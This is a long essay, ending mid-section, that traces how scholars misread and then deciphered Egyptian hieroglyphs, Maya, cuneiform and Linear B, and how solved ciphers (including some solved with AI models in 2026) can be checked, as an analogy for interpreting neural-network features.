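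Kircher came close to the truth at least once, when he connected the picture of water with the Coptic word for water, *mou*. Winand thinks Kircher recognized in this one case that a hieroglyph could record the sound of a particular language, and that this might have started him toward deciphering the script. Beinlich denies that it was a reading at all, let alone a correct one. He says Kircher looked for a Coptic word about water because the wavy line, which is really an n, happened to look like the letter M.

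Beinlich seems right about the sign, but Winand's point still holds. Kircher could have tested his hypothesis on other signs by taking the object in the picture, finding its Coptic name, and seeing whether the sounds made words. The test would have failed often, and some of the failures would have been instructive. Horapollo had passed over a similar hint in the name of the hawk. Kircher did follow up the word *mou*, but he connected it to "music" and speculated that music had begun in Egypt beside the water.

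Kircher treated the Coptic abbreviation for "God" similarly. He knew the ordinary explanation, and a word list he published confirms it. He rejected it in the *Prodromus*, partly because he had never seen the abbreviation on a monument, but mainly because he could not believe the Egyptians would write God's name so openly. He preferred a hidden reference to the god Ptah. Anyone who assumes that a text conceals its meaning can reject an explanation just for being plain, and the same assumption counted against Hermapion's translation.

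### What his critics doubted

Many people didn't believe Kircher, even though he was famous and his books had the backing of a pope and an emperor. The poet Quirinus Kuhlmann called his work words and nothing more. Leibniz, writing about the obelisk translations, said Kircher understood nothing about the subject. Even the Jesuit censors who read his manuscripts before publication had reservations about some passages.

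Historians often add Descartes to this list, because he wrote in 1643 that Kircher was more charlatan than scholar. But the letter, printed in Huygens's *Briefwisseling* (1914), is about Kircher's report that an Arab merchant gave him a substance that turned day and night to follow the sun. Descartes had heard that it was heliotrope seed and tried the experiment without success. The letter is good evidence that Kircher passed on tall stories, but not of what Descartes thought of the hieroglyph translations, most of which came out after Descartes died in 1650.

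Peiresc wanted Kircher to continue with Coptic and thought the attempt on the hieroglyphs premature. Early in their acquaintance, Kircher showed him an elegant interpretation of some signs on the Lateran obelisk. Peiresc noticed that Kircher had worked from a fanciful engraving, although the same book contained an accurate one, and Kircher admitted his embarrassment. He had interpreted an artist's invented signs just as elegantly as he would have interpreted real ones.

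Stolzenberg points out that most scholars doubted Kircher had found out what the hieroglyphs meant, but agreed with him that they were symbols of sacred mysteries. This view of hieroglyphs was dominant until at least the early eighteenth century.

Kircher's procedure was too loose. He divided signs as it suited him, supplied his own grammar and used sources he could not produce. His premise was also false, because the inscriptions recorded a language and, on obelisks, mostly praised kings. Scholars who shared the premise could still criticise the procedure by comparing engravings, asking to see Abenephius or counting the knots on a sign, but none of these checks would have exposed the false premise. With accurate drawings and honest citations, Kircher would have produced a more orderly theology and been just as wrong about what the inscriptions meant.

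The same distinction applies to interpretability. Researchers who share an assumption about what kind of thing a feature is can check one another's labels strictly and still learn little about whether the assumption is correct.

A few people had reason to question the premise. In a commentary of about 1500, the humanist Filippo Beroaldo had suggested that hieroglyphs could record ordinary speech. Peiresc pointed Kircher to the passage in Ammianus and told him it would teach him far more than Abenephius and the other eastern authors Kircher preferred. Peiresc died in 1637, thirteen years before Kircher rejected Hermapion in print.

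## What proved the symbolic readings wrong?

Eighteenth-century scholars gave up the idea that hieroglyphs hid secret wisdom, but scholars long continued to treat the signs as symbols. William Warburton, an English clergyman, argued in *The Divine Legation of Moses* (1738–1741) that the Egyptians had invented hieroglyphs for practical purposes, as other peoples had invented their own writing. If so, an obelisk might well praise a king, as Hermapion's translation had suggested. Warburton worked from classical authors rather than inscriptions, and Champollion later dismissed his system as speculation. Polis (2022), in *Le point de vue de Champollion sur son déchiffrement*, judges Warburton's advance on Kircher slight but real. Warburton's argument did not challenge the main premise of the symbolic readings, that every sign stood for an idea.

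People who studied the monuments did more to undermine that premise. In 1762 the abbé Jean-Jacques Barthélemy suggested that the oval rings around some groups of signs, now called cartouches, enclosed the names of kings or gods. Carsten Niebuhr, who visited Egypt in the 1760s, distinguished the writing from the pictures beside it, which Kircher had failed to do. Jørgen Zoëga, a Danish scholar, catalogued the signs on the obelisks in Rome and elsewhere. He concluded in 1797 that there were too few different signs for each to stand for a single word, and he suspected that some recorded sounds. Zoëga knew Coptic well, but he thought Europe did not yet have enough evidence for a decipherment and did not attempt one. On Polis's reading, Champollion seems to have believed that Zoëga might have deciphered the script first if he had lived longer.

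Joseph de Guignes, a member of the French academy, made a new mistake. In 1759 he published a memoir to prove that the Chinese were an Egyptian colony. He thought the two scripts looked and worked alike, so he derived Chinese writing from Egypt and tried to interpret hieroglyphic inscriptions with Chinese dictionaries. This was stricter than Kircher's method in one respect, because other people had compiled the dictionaries and de Guignes could not adjust them to suit an inscription, but it still failed because Chinese is unrelated to Egyptian.

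Chinese was more useful to scholars who did not believe that China had been an Egyptian colony. Chinese writers spell foreign names with characters chosen for their sound. In 1811 the Paris linguist Antoine-Isaac Silvestre de Sacy suggested that Egyptian scribes had done the same in the cartouches of Greek kings. The idea was fruitful, but it also let scholars accept a few sound-signs as an exception for foreign names and keep the symbolic theory for everything else.

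### Twenty-three years with the stone

The Greek text of the Rosetta Stone ends with an order to publish the decree in "sacred, and native, and Greek characters", so the French knew almost at once that they had a translation. They could do little with it, because most of the hieroglyphic text had broken off and the three versions did not match word for word. Scholars mostly started with the demotic text in the middle, which was in better condition.

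De Sacy found the names of Ptolemy, Alexander and Arsinoe in the demotic text of the Rosetta Stone in 1802. He expected an alphabet of 25 letters, because Plutarch mentions one, and gave up when he counted far more signs. Johan David Åkerblad, a Swedish diplomat who had studied with him, proposed 29 letters, about half of them correct, and recognised several words through his knowledge of Coptic. But demotic mixes signs for sounds with other kinds of sign, so an alphabet that worked on names failed on much of the rest, and Åkerblad gave up too.

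Nils Gustaf Palin, another Swedish diplomat, published an analysis of the stone's hieroglyphic text in 1804, but he still explained the signs as symbols. He also thought that translating the Psalms into Chinese and writing them in ancient characters would reproduce the texts of Egyptian papyri. The Greek translation did not prevent his symbolic reading, because it showed what the decree was about but not what each sign did. A reader who treats signs as symbols can divide a known meaning among them in a great many ways.

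Thomas Young began work on the stone in 1814. He matched groups of signs that recurred in the Egyptian texts with words that recurred in the Greek, and in an anonymous encyclopaedia article of 1819 he offered translations of 218 demotic words and 200 hieroglyphic ones. Polis, in *Deux siècles après Champollion*, finds many of these matches impressively accurate, but adds that Young could not actually read the words, because he had not worked out how the signs related to the Egyptian language. Young also saw that demotic signs had developed from hieroglyphs. He followed de Sacy's suggestion about foreign names and divided Ptolemy's cartouche into sounds:

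| Sign | Young, 1819 | Champollion, 1822 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| square | P | P |
| half-circle | T | T |
| flower with a bent stem | not essential | O |
| lion | LO or OLE | L |
| long, narrow sign | M or MA | M |
| two leaves | I | AI or long E |
| curved line | OS or OSH | S |

Either column gives a passable version of *Ptolemaios*, the Greek form of the name, so we cannot tell from this cartouche alone which is right. Young had less success elsewhere. He read one common cartouche as the name Arsinoe, but it contained the imperial title *Autokrator*. He noticed that scribes sometimes changed the order of its signs and reasonably but wrongly concluded that the signs could not be spelling sounds, since readers would not understand a word whose sounds had been rearranged. Of his thirteen sound values for hieroglyphic and demotic signs, six were right, three partly right and four wrong.

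Champollion had made no more progress by 1821, when he still believed that none of the Egyptian scripts recorded sounds. According to Polis, he changed his mind many times between then and 1824.

### Two names with letters in common

Champollion finished his *Letter to M. Dacier* on 22 September 1822. In it, he explained why he had begun to look for sounds in hieroglyphs. The demotic text on the Rosetta Stone spells Greek names by sound. He had already concluded that demotic signs were borrowed from hieratic, the cursive script of the priests, and that hieratic signs were a shorthand for hieroglyphs. He reasoned that some hieroglyphs should therefore represent sounds too. To confirm this, he needed two known names that shared several letters and were written in hieroglyphs. Only one such name, Ptolemy's, is left in the Rosetta Stone's hieroglyphic text.

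The second name came from an obelisk that the English collector William John Bankes had shipped home from Philae. One of its cartouches matched Ptolemy's. Another ended with two signs that mark the names of goddesses and queens, as Young had discovered, though the letter gives him no credit for it. A Greek inscription on the pedestal mentioned a King Ptolemy and two Cleopatras. It was not a translation of the hieroglyphs, so Champollion had good grounds for expecting Cleopatra's name in the second cartouche but could not be sure of it. If the signs did spell her name, however, those for L, E, O and P had to be the ones he knew from Ptolemy's, and they had to stand in the right places:

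| Place | Letter | Sign on the obelisk | In Ptolemy's cartouche |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | K | quarter-circle | absent, as it should be |
| 2 | L | lion | the L |
| 3 | E | leaf | doubled, for AI |
| 4 | O | flower with a bent stem | the O |
| 5 | P | square | the P |
| 6 | A | hawk | absent, as it should be |
| 7 | T | hand | absent, although the name has a T |
| 8 | R | mouth | absent, as it should be |
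| 9 | A | hawk again | absent, as it should be |

These nine signs can be arranged in 181,440 different orders. The lion, leaf, flower, square and both hawks all fall where the Greek spelling requires in only six of them, or about one in 30,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the phonetic reading, because scribes stacked signs in small groups and a decipherer has some choice about the order within a group. Still, if the signs were symbols, there would be no reason to expect their order to match the Greek spelling.

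Cleopatra's name is also evidence against Young's reading of Ptolemy's. If the lion stands for OLE, the O comes too early in "Cleopatra", and the flower, two signs later, has no sound left to represent.

The hand in seventh place was a failure. Champollion explained it by saying that the hand and the half-circle were homophones, different signs for one sound. A decipherer who can declare any two signs homophones can rescue any bad fit, so this would have been a poor excuse if he had left it there. But scribes often wrote the same name more than once, and where they had put one sign in place of another, he could check whether the two were interchangeable. Two cartouches at Karnak both contain the name of Alexander, for example. One has a curved line for its first S and a pair of sceptres for its second, while the other has the sceptres in both places. (Egyptologists now transcribe the hand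 as *d*, so Champollion was only roughly right that the two signs were equivalent. Scribes used both for the Greek T.)

The first Alexander cartouche also shows how the list of sound values grew. The signs Champollion already knew gave AL?SE?TR?, with three signs unread. Filling the gaps with K, N and S produced ALKSENTRS, very nearly the demotic spelling of Alexander. This gave him three new values, which he then had to test on other names.

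### Emperors on the obelisks

The Roman emperors were a harder test, because their names had not been used to fix the first values. Champollion read Tiberius, Domitian, Trajan, Hadrian and Antoninus, often with titles that matched the Greek legends on coins minted in Egypt. On the obelisk that carried Hadrian's name, he also found the name and title of Hadrian's wife, "Sabina Augusta". On the Pamphilian obelisk, he found Domitian's titles and a phrase about receiving the throne from his father, correctly named as Vespasian. The same phrase, without the name, appears in the tenth line of the Rosetta Stone's hieroglyphs.

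Some reliefs at Philae reminded Champollion of a scene that the Rosetta decree had ordered for every temple, in which a god presents a symbol of victory to King Ptolemy. He expected to read Ptolemy's name beside them, but the signs spelled "Emperor Caesar". He could discover that his guess was wrong because he had fixed the sound of each sign before he came to the reliefs. Kircher, who settled an obelisk's theme in advance, never seems to have had a surprise of this kind.

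Champollion's sign values could be tested. Wrong values would mostly have produced gibberish strings of consonants, and Greek and Roman writers had left lists of the rulers whose names ought to appear. Kircher also reused fixed values on new texts, but that was not enough by itself, because his values produced sentences about sacred moisture, which no outside record could contradict.

A sceptic could still object that Champollion's method was too flexible. He allowed scribes to leave out vowels, confuse L with R and choose among several signs for one sound, and he accepted four spellings of *Autokrator*. His account of where the sounds came from was even looser. He thought each sign took the first sound of the Egyptian word for what it showed, so a mouth, *ro* in Coptic, stood for R. An animal on the Pamphilian obelisk stood for B, but Kircher's engraving was too crude to show which animal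 it was. Champollion offered six candidates, including a cow, a goat and a jackal, all with Coptic names beginning with B. Like Horapollo's natural history, an explanation that fits six animals equally well rules out very little.

The sound values did not depend on it, though, because Champollion had taken them from the names. The loose spelling is a bigger problem for a short name than for a long one like "Emperor Caesar Domitian Augustus", where many signs have to fit together. Polis still thinks the Coptic words mattered a great deal, because they connected the signs to the language of the pharaohs, a link Young lacked.

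### Ramesses and Thutmose

None of this had yet refuted the symbolic theory. Champollion still described Egyptian writing as "essentially ideographic", meaning that its signs stood for ideas, and he treated the writing of sounds as a secondary device. All the names he analysed belonged to Greek or Roman rulers and their families, so de Sacy's exception for foreign names could cover them all. He held back his evidence of sound-signs in older texts for a later work.

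That evidence included the names of two native kings:

1. A cartouche from the temple of Abu Simbel has four signs. The first is a disc, which Champollion took for the sun, *re* in Coptic. The last two are the same sign, which he already knew as S.
2. This gives *re*, an unknown sign, S and S. Manetho, an Egyptian priest who wrote a history of his country in the third century BC, mentions kings named Ramesses. The unknown sign should therefore be M.
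3. On the Rosetta Stone, the supposed M and S occur together where the Greek text has a word for birth. The Coptic for "birth" is *mise*.
4. Another cartouche has an ibis followed by the same M and S. The ibis was a known symbol of the god Thoth, so the name should be Thothmes, and Manetho has a king called Tuthmosis.

Both kings lived many centuries before Alexander. Their scribes wrote each king's Egyptian name by combining a picture that stood for a god with signs that stood for sounds. Neither the symbolic theory nor the exception for foreigners allowed for this combination.

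*Le Centenaire du Déchiffrement des Hiéroglyphes par Champollion*, a centenary lecture to the Belgian academy, retold the traditional story, in which Champollion made the discovery on the morning of 14 September 1822 while looking at drawings newly arrived from Egypt. He then ran to his brother, cried "Je tiens mon affaire!" ("I've got it!") and collapsed. Fournet (2022) traces the scene to an 1856 biography. Quack (2025), in *Champollion's Decipherment. Is 1822 the Epochal Year?*, seriously doubts that the insights about Ramesses and Thutmose came that morning. Polis accepts that Champollion could read such names by then and suggests he held them back because he could not yet explain the whole system. The letter contains neither name, so the dating has to rest on other evidence, but the argument from the names does not depend on the date.

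Champollion soon found evidence outside the cartouches too. He found the name of Antinous, a Roman who was never a ruler, spelled by sound without a cartouche. He also compared hieroglyphic texts that seemed to have the same content but different spellings. Where one text had a different sign from the other, the two signs probably shared a sound. He listed these pairs without using any names, so the list could easily have conflicted with the sound values he had worked out from royal names, but the two agreed.

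The number of signs was also evidence against the symbolic readings. An account from San José State University reports that Champollion, rather late in his work, counted 1,419 hieroglyphic signs on the Rosetta Stone against 486 Greek words, or nearly three signs per word. If each sign expressed a whole idea, the Egyptian version would have needed about three ideas for every Greek word. This was very hard to believe, though the count did not prove that the signs were sounds, because several symbols might combine to make one word, as Zoëga had realised. Anyone with a copy of the stone could have made the same count twenty years earlier.

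Champollion also counted the different signs in use and arrived at 864. That is too many for an alphabet, which usually has between twenty and thirty signs, and too few for a script with a separate sign for every word, which needs thousands. He concluded in his *Précis* of 1824 that the script was figurative, symbolic and phonetic all at once, sometimes almost within a single word. He admitted there that he had long shared the error he was now correcting, and said the facts had forced him to give it up.

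### Seyffarth and the Canopus Decree

The *Précis* did not end the argument, because Champollion's results were still limited. Quack points out that nobody could read a single Egyptian text with the results of 1822, or translate one accurately with those of 1824, and that Champollion, like Young, was still guessing in places. Champollion believed that every sound-sign stood for a single sound and listed more than two hundred of them, while the modern count of one-consonant signs is 24. For example, he read the middle sign in Ramesses's name as M, when it stands for *ms*. He still read the name correctly because the S that follows only repeats a sound already written.

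Heinrich Julius Klaproth, a German orientalist in Paris, attacked Champollion's decipherment for years. Burkard's *Ein Brief des Orientalisten Klaproth zum Tode Champollions* prints a letter that Klaproth wrote eight days after Champollion died in March 1832. Klaproth called the work more famous than productive and wanted a committee to examine the discoveries, "real or imaginary", before anyone published the manuscripts. Despite his hostility, the request was not unreasonable, because so few people could check the translations. Burkard dates the general acceptance of Champollion's work to around the middle of the century.

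Gustav Seyffarth held out longest. He argued with Champollion in public in 1826, published an Egyptian grammar in 1855 and defended his system until he died in 1885. Seyffarth agreed that hieroglyphs recorded sounds but assigned the sounds by different rules. In the later form of his system, a sign generally stood for the consonants in the name of the thing it showed. For signs like *ms*, this was closer to the truth than Champollion's one sound per sign. A rival system like this could survive for decades because most inscriptions had no translation beside them, so each side could produce a reading and call the other's absurd.

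Meanwhile other scholars were correcting Champollion's system. In 1837 the Prussian philologist Karl Richard Lepsius explained the two- and three-consonant signs and the extra signs that only confirm a sound. He also cut the list of one-consonant signs to thirty. In 1856 Emmanuel de Rougé published the first translations of Egyptian literary works. They made sense as stories and poems, which supported the system, although Kircher's admirers had also found sense in his translations.

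In 1866 Lepsius discovered the Canopus Decree, a stone with largely intact hieroglyphic, demotic and Greek versions of one text. Egyptologists had already settled their sign values and most of their grammar, so they could translate the hieroglyphs by the established method and compare the result with the Greek, phrase by phrase. A wrong system might have fitted the Rosetta Stone because its makers had adjusted it to that stone, but they could not have adjusted it to a text they had never seen. The translation agreed with the Greek closely enough to put the method beyond reasonable doubt.

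This was a test on unseen text, and it was stricter than any Champollion had been able to try. A reader can guess a royal name from its setting and stop looking once the signs fit. A long decree also tests verbs, word order and the small grammatical words that nobody thinks of guessing. Scholars of cuneiform had run a different kind of test on a new text in 1857. Anyone who wants to test readings of a neural network as the decree tested readings of hieroglyphs first needs an equivalent of the Greek text to check them against.

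The Canopus decree was a limited test because, like the Rosetta Stone, it was written by priests honouring one of the Ptolemies and used much of the same official vocabulary. It could not show that Egyptologists were equally good at reading a love poem or a text two thousand years older. For those, they relied on the same signs and grammar continuing to work from one text to the next, and they have corrected details ever since. The test also did not convert Seyffarth, who kept to his own system for another nineteen years.

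## Were other lost scripts misread in the same way?

Egypt alone can't show whether the mistake is typical. If people naturally take unfamiliar signs for symbols, the same theory should have appeared wherever readers lost a script. Scholars of Maya writing did adopt it, and they still held it in the twentieth century, long after Champollion.

### The Maya "alphabet"

Maya scribes in Mexico and Central America packed their signs into square blocks, and many of the signs are recognisable as faces, hands or animals. In the 1560s Diego de Landa, a Spanish friar who had burned a great many Maya books, asked a literate Maya man to write out the alphabet. Maya writing had signs for syllables and whole words rather than letters, so the man apparently listened to the Spanish name of each letter and drew the syllable closest in sound. For B, which Spaniards call *be*, he drew the sign for *be*. Landa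 recorded the signs as letters. His labels were close to right, but he misunderstood how the signs worked, much as Horapollo had with the hare.

Charles-Étienne Brasseur de Bourbourg, a French priest, found a copy of Landa's manuscript in Madrid and published it in 1864. He then used Landa's letters to translate a Maya almanac for priests as the story of a land destroyed by a catastrophe. After more failures of this kind, most specialists decided that Landa's list was worthless, although the failures had shown only that it was not an alphabet.

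By 1950 the leading authority on Maya writing was Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist. He believed that the signs stood mostly for words and ideas, and that the inscriptions were about time, the stars and the gods rather than kings. He had some evidence for this, because scholars had worked out the Maya calendar decades earlier and dates do fill much of the inscriptions. But he was judging the rest of the text, which he couldn't read, by those dates.

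In 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a scholar in Leningrad, treated Landa's signs as syllables. In one of the few surviving Maya books, two signs stand above a picture of a turkey, and the first is Landa's *cu*. The Yucatec Maya word for turkey is *cutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*, with a silent final vowel. The same sign comes first in a pair above a picture of a dog, and the second sign in that pair is one of Landa's signs for L. If it is *lu*, the pair spells *tzul*, an old word for dog. In another place, the sequence of numbers requires eleven, *buluc*. The first sign there is damaged, but the next two are *lu* and *cu*. Champollion had used the same kind of cross-check on the names Ptolemy and Cleopatra.

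Thompson attacked the article in 1953, treating it largely as Soviet propaganda. Several of Knorozov's other readings were wrong, which made the method easier to dismiss. Support came slowly and from different kinds of evidence. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff, working in the United States, showed that the dates on one city's monuments fell into groups that each spanned no more than a human lifetime, so the texts probably recorded the reigns of rulers. She could show this without knowing how any sign sounded. David Kelley, an American archaeologist, applied Knorozov's syllables to inscriptions at Chichén Itzá and got the name Kakupacal, which Maya chronicles from the colonial period give to a war captain. At Palenque, scribes wrote the name of King Pakal, which means "shield", sometimes with a picture of a shield and sometimes with the syllables *pa*, *ka* and *la*.

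Thompson accepted that the inscriptions were about kings but never accepted the phonetic readings. Most specialists came to accept those readings in the decade after his death in 1975. Landa's list had been in print for 88 years before Knorozov used it correctly, and his proposal took at least another 25 years to gain general acceptance.

### Cuneiform and the sealed envelopes

The peoples of the ancient Near East used cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped strokes, for about a dozen languages. Wedges don't look like pictures, and few people took them for symbols. The University of Hamburg's *They Were Mistaken!* (2026) names one traveller who thought the signs were cabalistic, but the other early theories were that they were decoration, marks left by volcanoes, or a way of writing Chinese or Irish.

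Anton Lichtenstein, a pastor and professor of theology, published the first complete translation of a cuneiform inscription in 1801. He took the signs for letters of an early Arabic script with superfluous strokes, removed those strokes, and read the result as Aramaic. His translation was a speech urging mourning women to be chaste and devoted to their husbands. The inscription actually records a father's gift of farmland to his daughter on her marriage. Although Lichtenstein treated every sign as a letter rather than a symbol, he could still read a legal document as a sermon because he was free to decide which strokes counted.

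Georg Friedrich Grotefend, a German classicist, made real progress a year later. He chose the simplest of three scripts found side by side at Persepolis in Iran, and guessed that its inscriptions named Persian kings in a formula, "X, king, son of Y". One inscription gave the father no royal title. This fit Darius, whose father was not a king, and the signs repeated where the names Darius and Xerxes share letters. According to the University of Hamburg's *The decipherment of cuneiform writing* (2015), Grotefend identified about a quarter of the Old Persian signs, and the English officer Henry Rawlinson completed the work 45 years later. Scholars could then use the Persian text to work on the Akkadian version beside it.

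Akkadian was much harder. It had hundreds of signs, and one sign could stand for any of several syllables or for a whole word. That freedom in reading the signs invited distrust, and Torres Torres describes general scepticism among academics. In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a newly found inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I. Rawlinson was about to publish his own. Talbot reasoned that sceptics would attribute any later agreement with Rawlinson to his authority, but that agreement between independent translations would be evidence that the method was sound. The society also asked Rawlinson, the Irish clergyman Edward Hincks and the Paris scholar Jules Oppert for sealed translations, and a committee opened the envelopes in May.

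The examiners found the agreement remarkable. In all four translations, King Tiglath-Pileser describes his campaigns and the temples he built, and the numbers mostly match. The translators had also often marked the same passages as doubtful. But Hincks and Oppert had finished no more than about half of the 54 paragraphs, and some differences were large. Rawlinson translated one phrase as 300 fugitive heretics and Hincks translated it as 300 fugitive female slaves. In the account of the king's hunt, Rawlinson had wild buffaloes, Talbot left the word as *amsi*, and Hincks correctly had elephants.

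The modern edition in Oracc, an online library of cuneiform texts, makes it possible to mark the four papers:

| | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert | Oracc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| storm god | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao | Adad |
| plunder | moveables, wealth, valuables | women, etc. | women, slaves, cattle | captives, herds, treasures | booty, possessions, property |
| conquered land | Comukha | Kummikhi | Qummukh | Dummukh | Katmuhi |
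| mountain | Likkuna | Tarkhuna | not translated | Tarhuna | Tarhuna |
| kingdom | Kindari | Kindari (?) | not translated | Kindari | Dardari |
| kingdom | Pilakinna | Pilakinni | not translated | Pilakinni | Piladarni |

The four names for the storm god are a harmless failure. Scribes wrote his name with a sign for the whole word, so knowing the sounds of other signs did not help, but everyone could still tell from the context that he sent storms. The last two rows are more troubling because Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert agreed on a wrong reading. All three read *kin* where the modern edition has *dar*, in two different names.

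The decipherers could share a mistake because they had not learned the script separately. Lion and Michel write that they had worked closely together for years and passed their results to one another. Horace Hayman Wilson, one of the examiners, thought at the time that the names matched partly because the others had adopted sign values from Rawlinson and Hincks. The agreement between the sealed translations therefore showed that the method left little to the translator's fancy, but not that each value was correct. Two careful pupils of Kircher might also have agreed that a snake meant life. The decipherers had a better claim to be right because their values came from texts with a Persian translation beside them. Egyptologists would similarly have the Greek text of the Canopus Decree to check their readings against later.

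### Linear B, with no translation at all

Arthur Evans, an English archaeologist, began digging up clay tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900, written in a script he called Linear B. No bilingual text has ever been found, and nobody knew what language the tablets were in. Evans was sure that it was not Greek, because he thought Cretan civilisation had been independent of the Greeks and superior to them. He noticed that two signs beside a drawing of a foal resembled signs from Cyprus with the values *po* and *lo*, which would give the Greek word for foal, *polos*, but he dismissed this as a coincidence.

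Alice Kober, an American classicist, refused to guess at sounds or languages and studied only how the signs were used. Perono Cacciafoco explains in *The lonely life of a glyph-breaker* that she showed the words changed their endings according to grammar. She found groups of words that began alike and then differed in a regular way. If each sign stands for a consonant and a vowel, a change of ending often keeps the consonant and replaces the vowel, as in *to* and *ti*. Two such signs must share a consonant, even if nobody knows which one.

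The English architect Michael Ventris extended this into a grid, placing signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. Assigning a sound to one sign then fixed the consonant of every other sign in its row and the vowel of every other sign in its column. At eighteen, Ventris had published the idea that the language was related to Etruscan, and he still favoured it in early 1952. That spring he guessed that some of Kober's groups were names of Cretan towns. The sound values for *Amnisos*, the harbour of Knossos, also produced *ko-no-so*, Knossos itself, and as he filled in the grid, ordinary words turned out to be Greek. He at first called the idea that the language was Greek a frivolous digression, but by July he was announcing it on the radio.

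Ventris was as wrong about the language as Evans. He thought it was related to Etruscan, but his grid did not depend on that guess, so it could produce a result he didn't want.

Sceptics could still complain about the spelling rules. Linear B has no separate signs for L and R and leaves out many final consonants, so *pa-te* can be the Greek for "father" or for "all". Then in 1953 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's values on a tablet from his own excavations at Pylos, which had played no part in the solution. It lists vessels, with a drawing and a number after each description:

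| Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | Drawing and number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ti-ri-po-de* | tripods | tripod cauldron, 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-handled | jar with four handles, 1 |
| *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-handled | jar with three handles, 1 |
| *a-no-we* | without handles | jar with no handles, 1 |

The drawings served as a key, because a wrong set of values was unlikely to produce the Greek for "four" beside a jar with four handles and the Greek for "three" beside a jar with three. Most scholars accepted the solution within a few years. The false premise about the language had lasted for half a century.

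### The Phaistos Disc

The Phaistos Disc is a piece of fired clay found in Crete in 1908, with about 240 impressions of 45 signs. Some are clearly pictures, including a walking man and a plumed head. In 1931 F. G. Gordon read the disc as a kind of poem in Basque, in 1988 Steven Fischer read it as a call to arms in Greek, and in 2004 a Dutch team read it as a letter about land, written in Luwian, a language of ancient Turkey. At most one of these readings is right, and dozens of others have been proposed.

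Each sign on the disc occurs only about five times on average, and no other substantial text in the same signs has been found. Knorozov could take a sign's sound value from the Maya word for turkey and test it in the word for dog, but a reading of the whole disc leaves no further text to test it on. Perono Cacciafoco has the same problem with the Singapore Stone, whose signs occur nowhere else. His team built a program to guess the missing signs, but he says this would not decipher the text. Kircher also restored the missing parts of an obelisk without being able to read its signs.

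### How to check a solved cipher

A cipher is usually easier to solve than a lost script, because it hides a known language and follows a rule that somebody chose. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, quotes Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, as saying that most of the list had been solved since mid-September. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's marshals about where troops were stationed. *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (Sciortino, 2026) describes a beginner who used the same model to break a German Enigma message from 1941.

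In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church said the result was "mechanically testable". Anyone can apply the proposed key to the symbols and check whether the same French comes out. A match shows only that the solver applied the key correctly. How likely the key is to be right depends on how many other keys the solver could have tried and how much text the key had to fit.

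Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, wants anyone who proposes a solution to count those choices. His smallest example is an eight-letter note in the margin of an Elizabethan poem. Moving every letter twelve places along the alphabet gives LO: LESTER, for Lord Leicester. The alphabet of the time had 24 letters, so there were only 24 possible shifts, but about 110 billion strings of eight letters. If as many as 10,000 of those strings made sense, the chance that any shift produced one by accident is 24 × 10,000 divided by 110 billion, or about one in 458,000. Eight letters are enough here because the solver had almost no choices to make, but a method that allows more choices needs far more text.

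Shapiro contrasts this with R. H. Winnick's claim that Shakespeare hid the name Wriothesley in his sonnets. Three lines contain all its letters twice. Winnick checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often, which should have led him to drop the claim. Instead, he defended his three lines as poetically important.

A solution can also pass a harder test by working on a second text. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, printed 64 numbers in two lines of 32 at the end of a book in 1653. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found the rule for reading them in 44 minutes. The book contains 32 numbered petitions. Each number in a line picks out a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letters of those words spell a rhymed prayer for Charles II. A similar rule, with pages in place of petitions, turns 285 numbers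 in another of Urquhart's books into a longer royalist prayer, though the fit is less exact. Of 275 readable positions, 231 are exact and the rest are off by one to three words. Nine further letters make no sense, and Jaff printed them as they stood, which was more honest than finding a meaning for them.

A reader of Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) linked to a supposed refutation, and others pointed out that a London copy of the 1653 book lacks the numbers. A later commenter on Schneier on Security (2026) found a copy in Edinburgh that has them. Checking other copies was sensible because Kircher had once interpreted signs that an engraver made up.

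### Two scripts out of four

The symbolic theory dominated the study of two of the four deciphered scripts, Egyptian and Maya. Both use recognisable pictures, and outsiders credited both peoples with priestly wisdom. The theory had little influence on the study of cuneiform. In Linear B, numerals and drawings of goods showed from the start that most tablets were lists. So people do not seem to adopt the theory whenever they meet signs they cannot read, and anyone who predicts the same error for neural networks has to show that the networks share the features that encouraged it in Egyptian and Maya.

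In all four cases, influential scholars made a broader mistake. They accepted a false premise about what the signs recorded and then discounted evidence against it, as Evans did with the foal. Finding lofty content in a routine text was also common, though Lichtenstein did so while reading the signs as an alphabet.

Two out of four can't be treated as a general rate, because people remember these decipherments partly for how long they took and how badly they went wrong at first. Other scripts were read quickly. Jean-Jacques Barthélemy, who made the suggestion about cartouches, read the script of Palmyra in Syria in 1754, soon after accurate copies were published with Greek beside them. Archaeologists found the first tablets in Ugaritic, a cuneiform alphabet, in 1929, and scholars could read most of the signs within two years. People rarely cite these cases as warnings, and including them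 would make the symbolic error look rarer.

The list of known misreadings may also leave out the worst cases, because historians can count an error only after somebody has deciphered the script. Perono Cacciafoco observes that the scripts still unread mostly lack enough text, a known context or a parallel in another language, and a false reading is hardest to disprove under those conditions. The AI solutions are a selected group as well. Tomokiyo thinks the ciphers still unsolved are the ones with little relevant data, and Jaff had told the model to avoid any that could support many plausible answers.

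## Does each neuron or feature stand for one idea?

The scholars who misread Egyptian and Maya writing assumed that each sign stood for an idea. The closest assumption in interpretability is that each neuron or feature stands for one concept that a person could name. Few researchers would defend this without exceptions, but researchers usually label each neuron or feature with one short phrase, as if it were true.

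### Labels from the strongest examples

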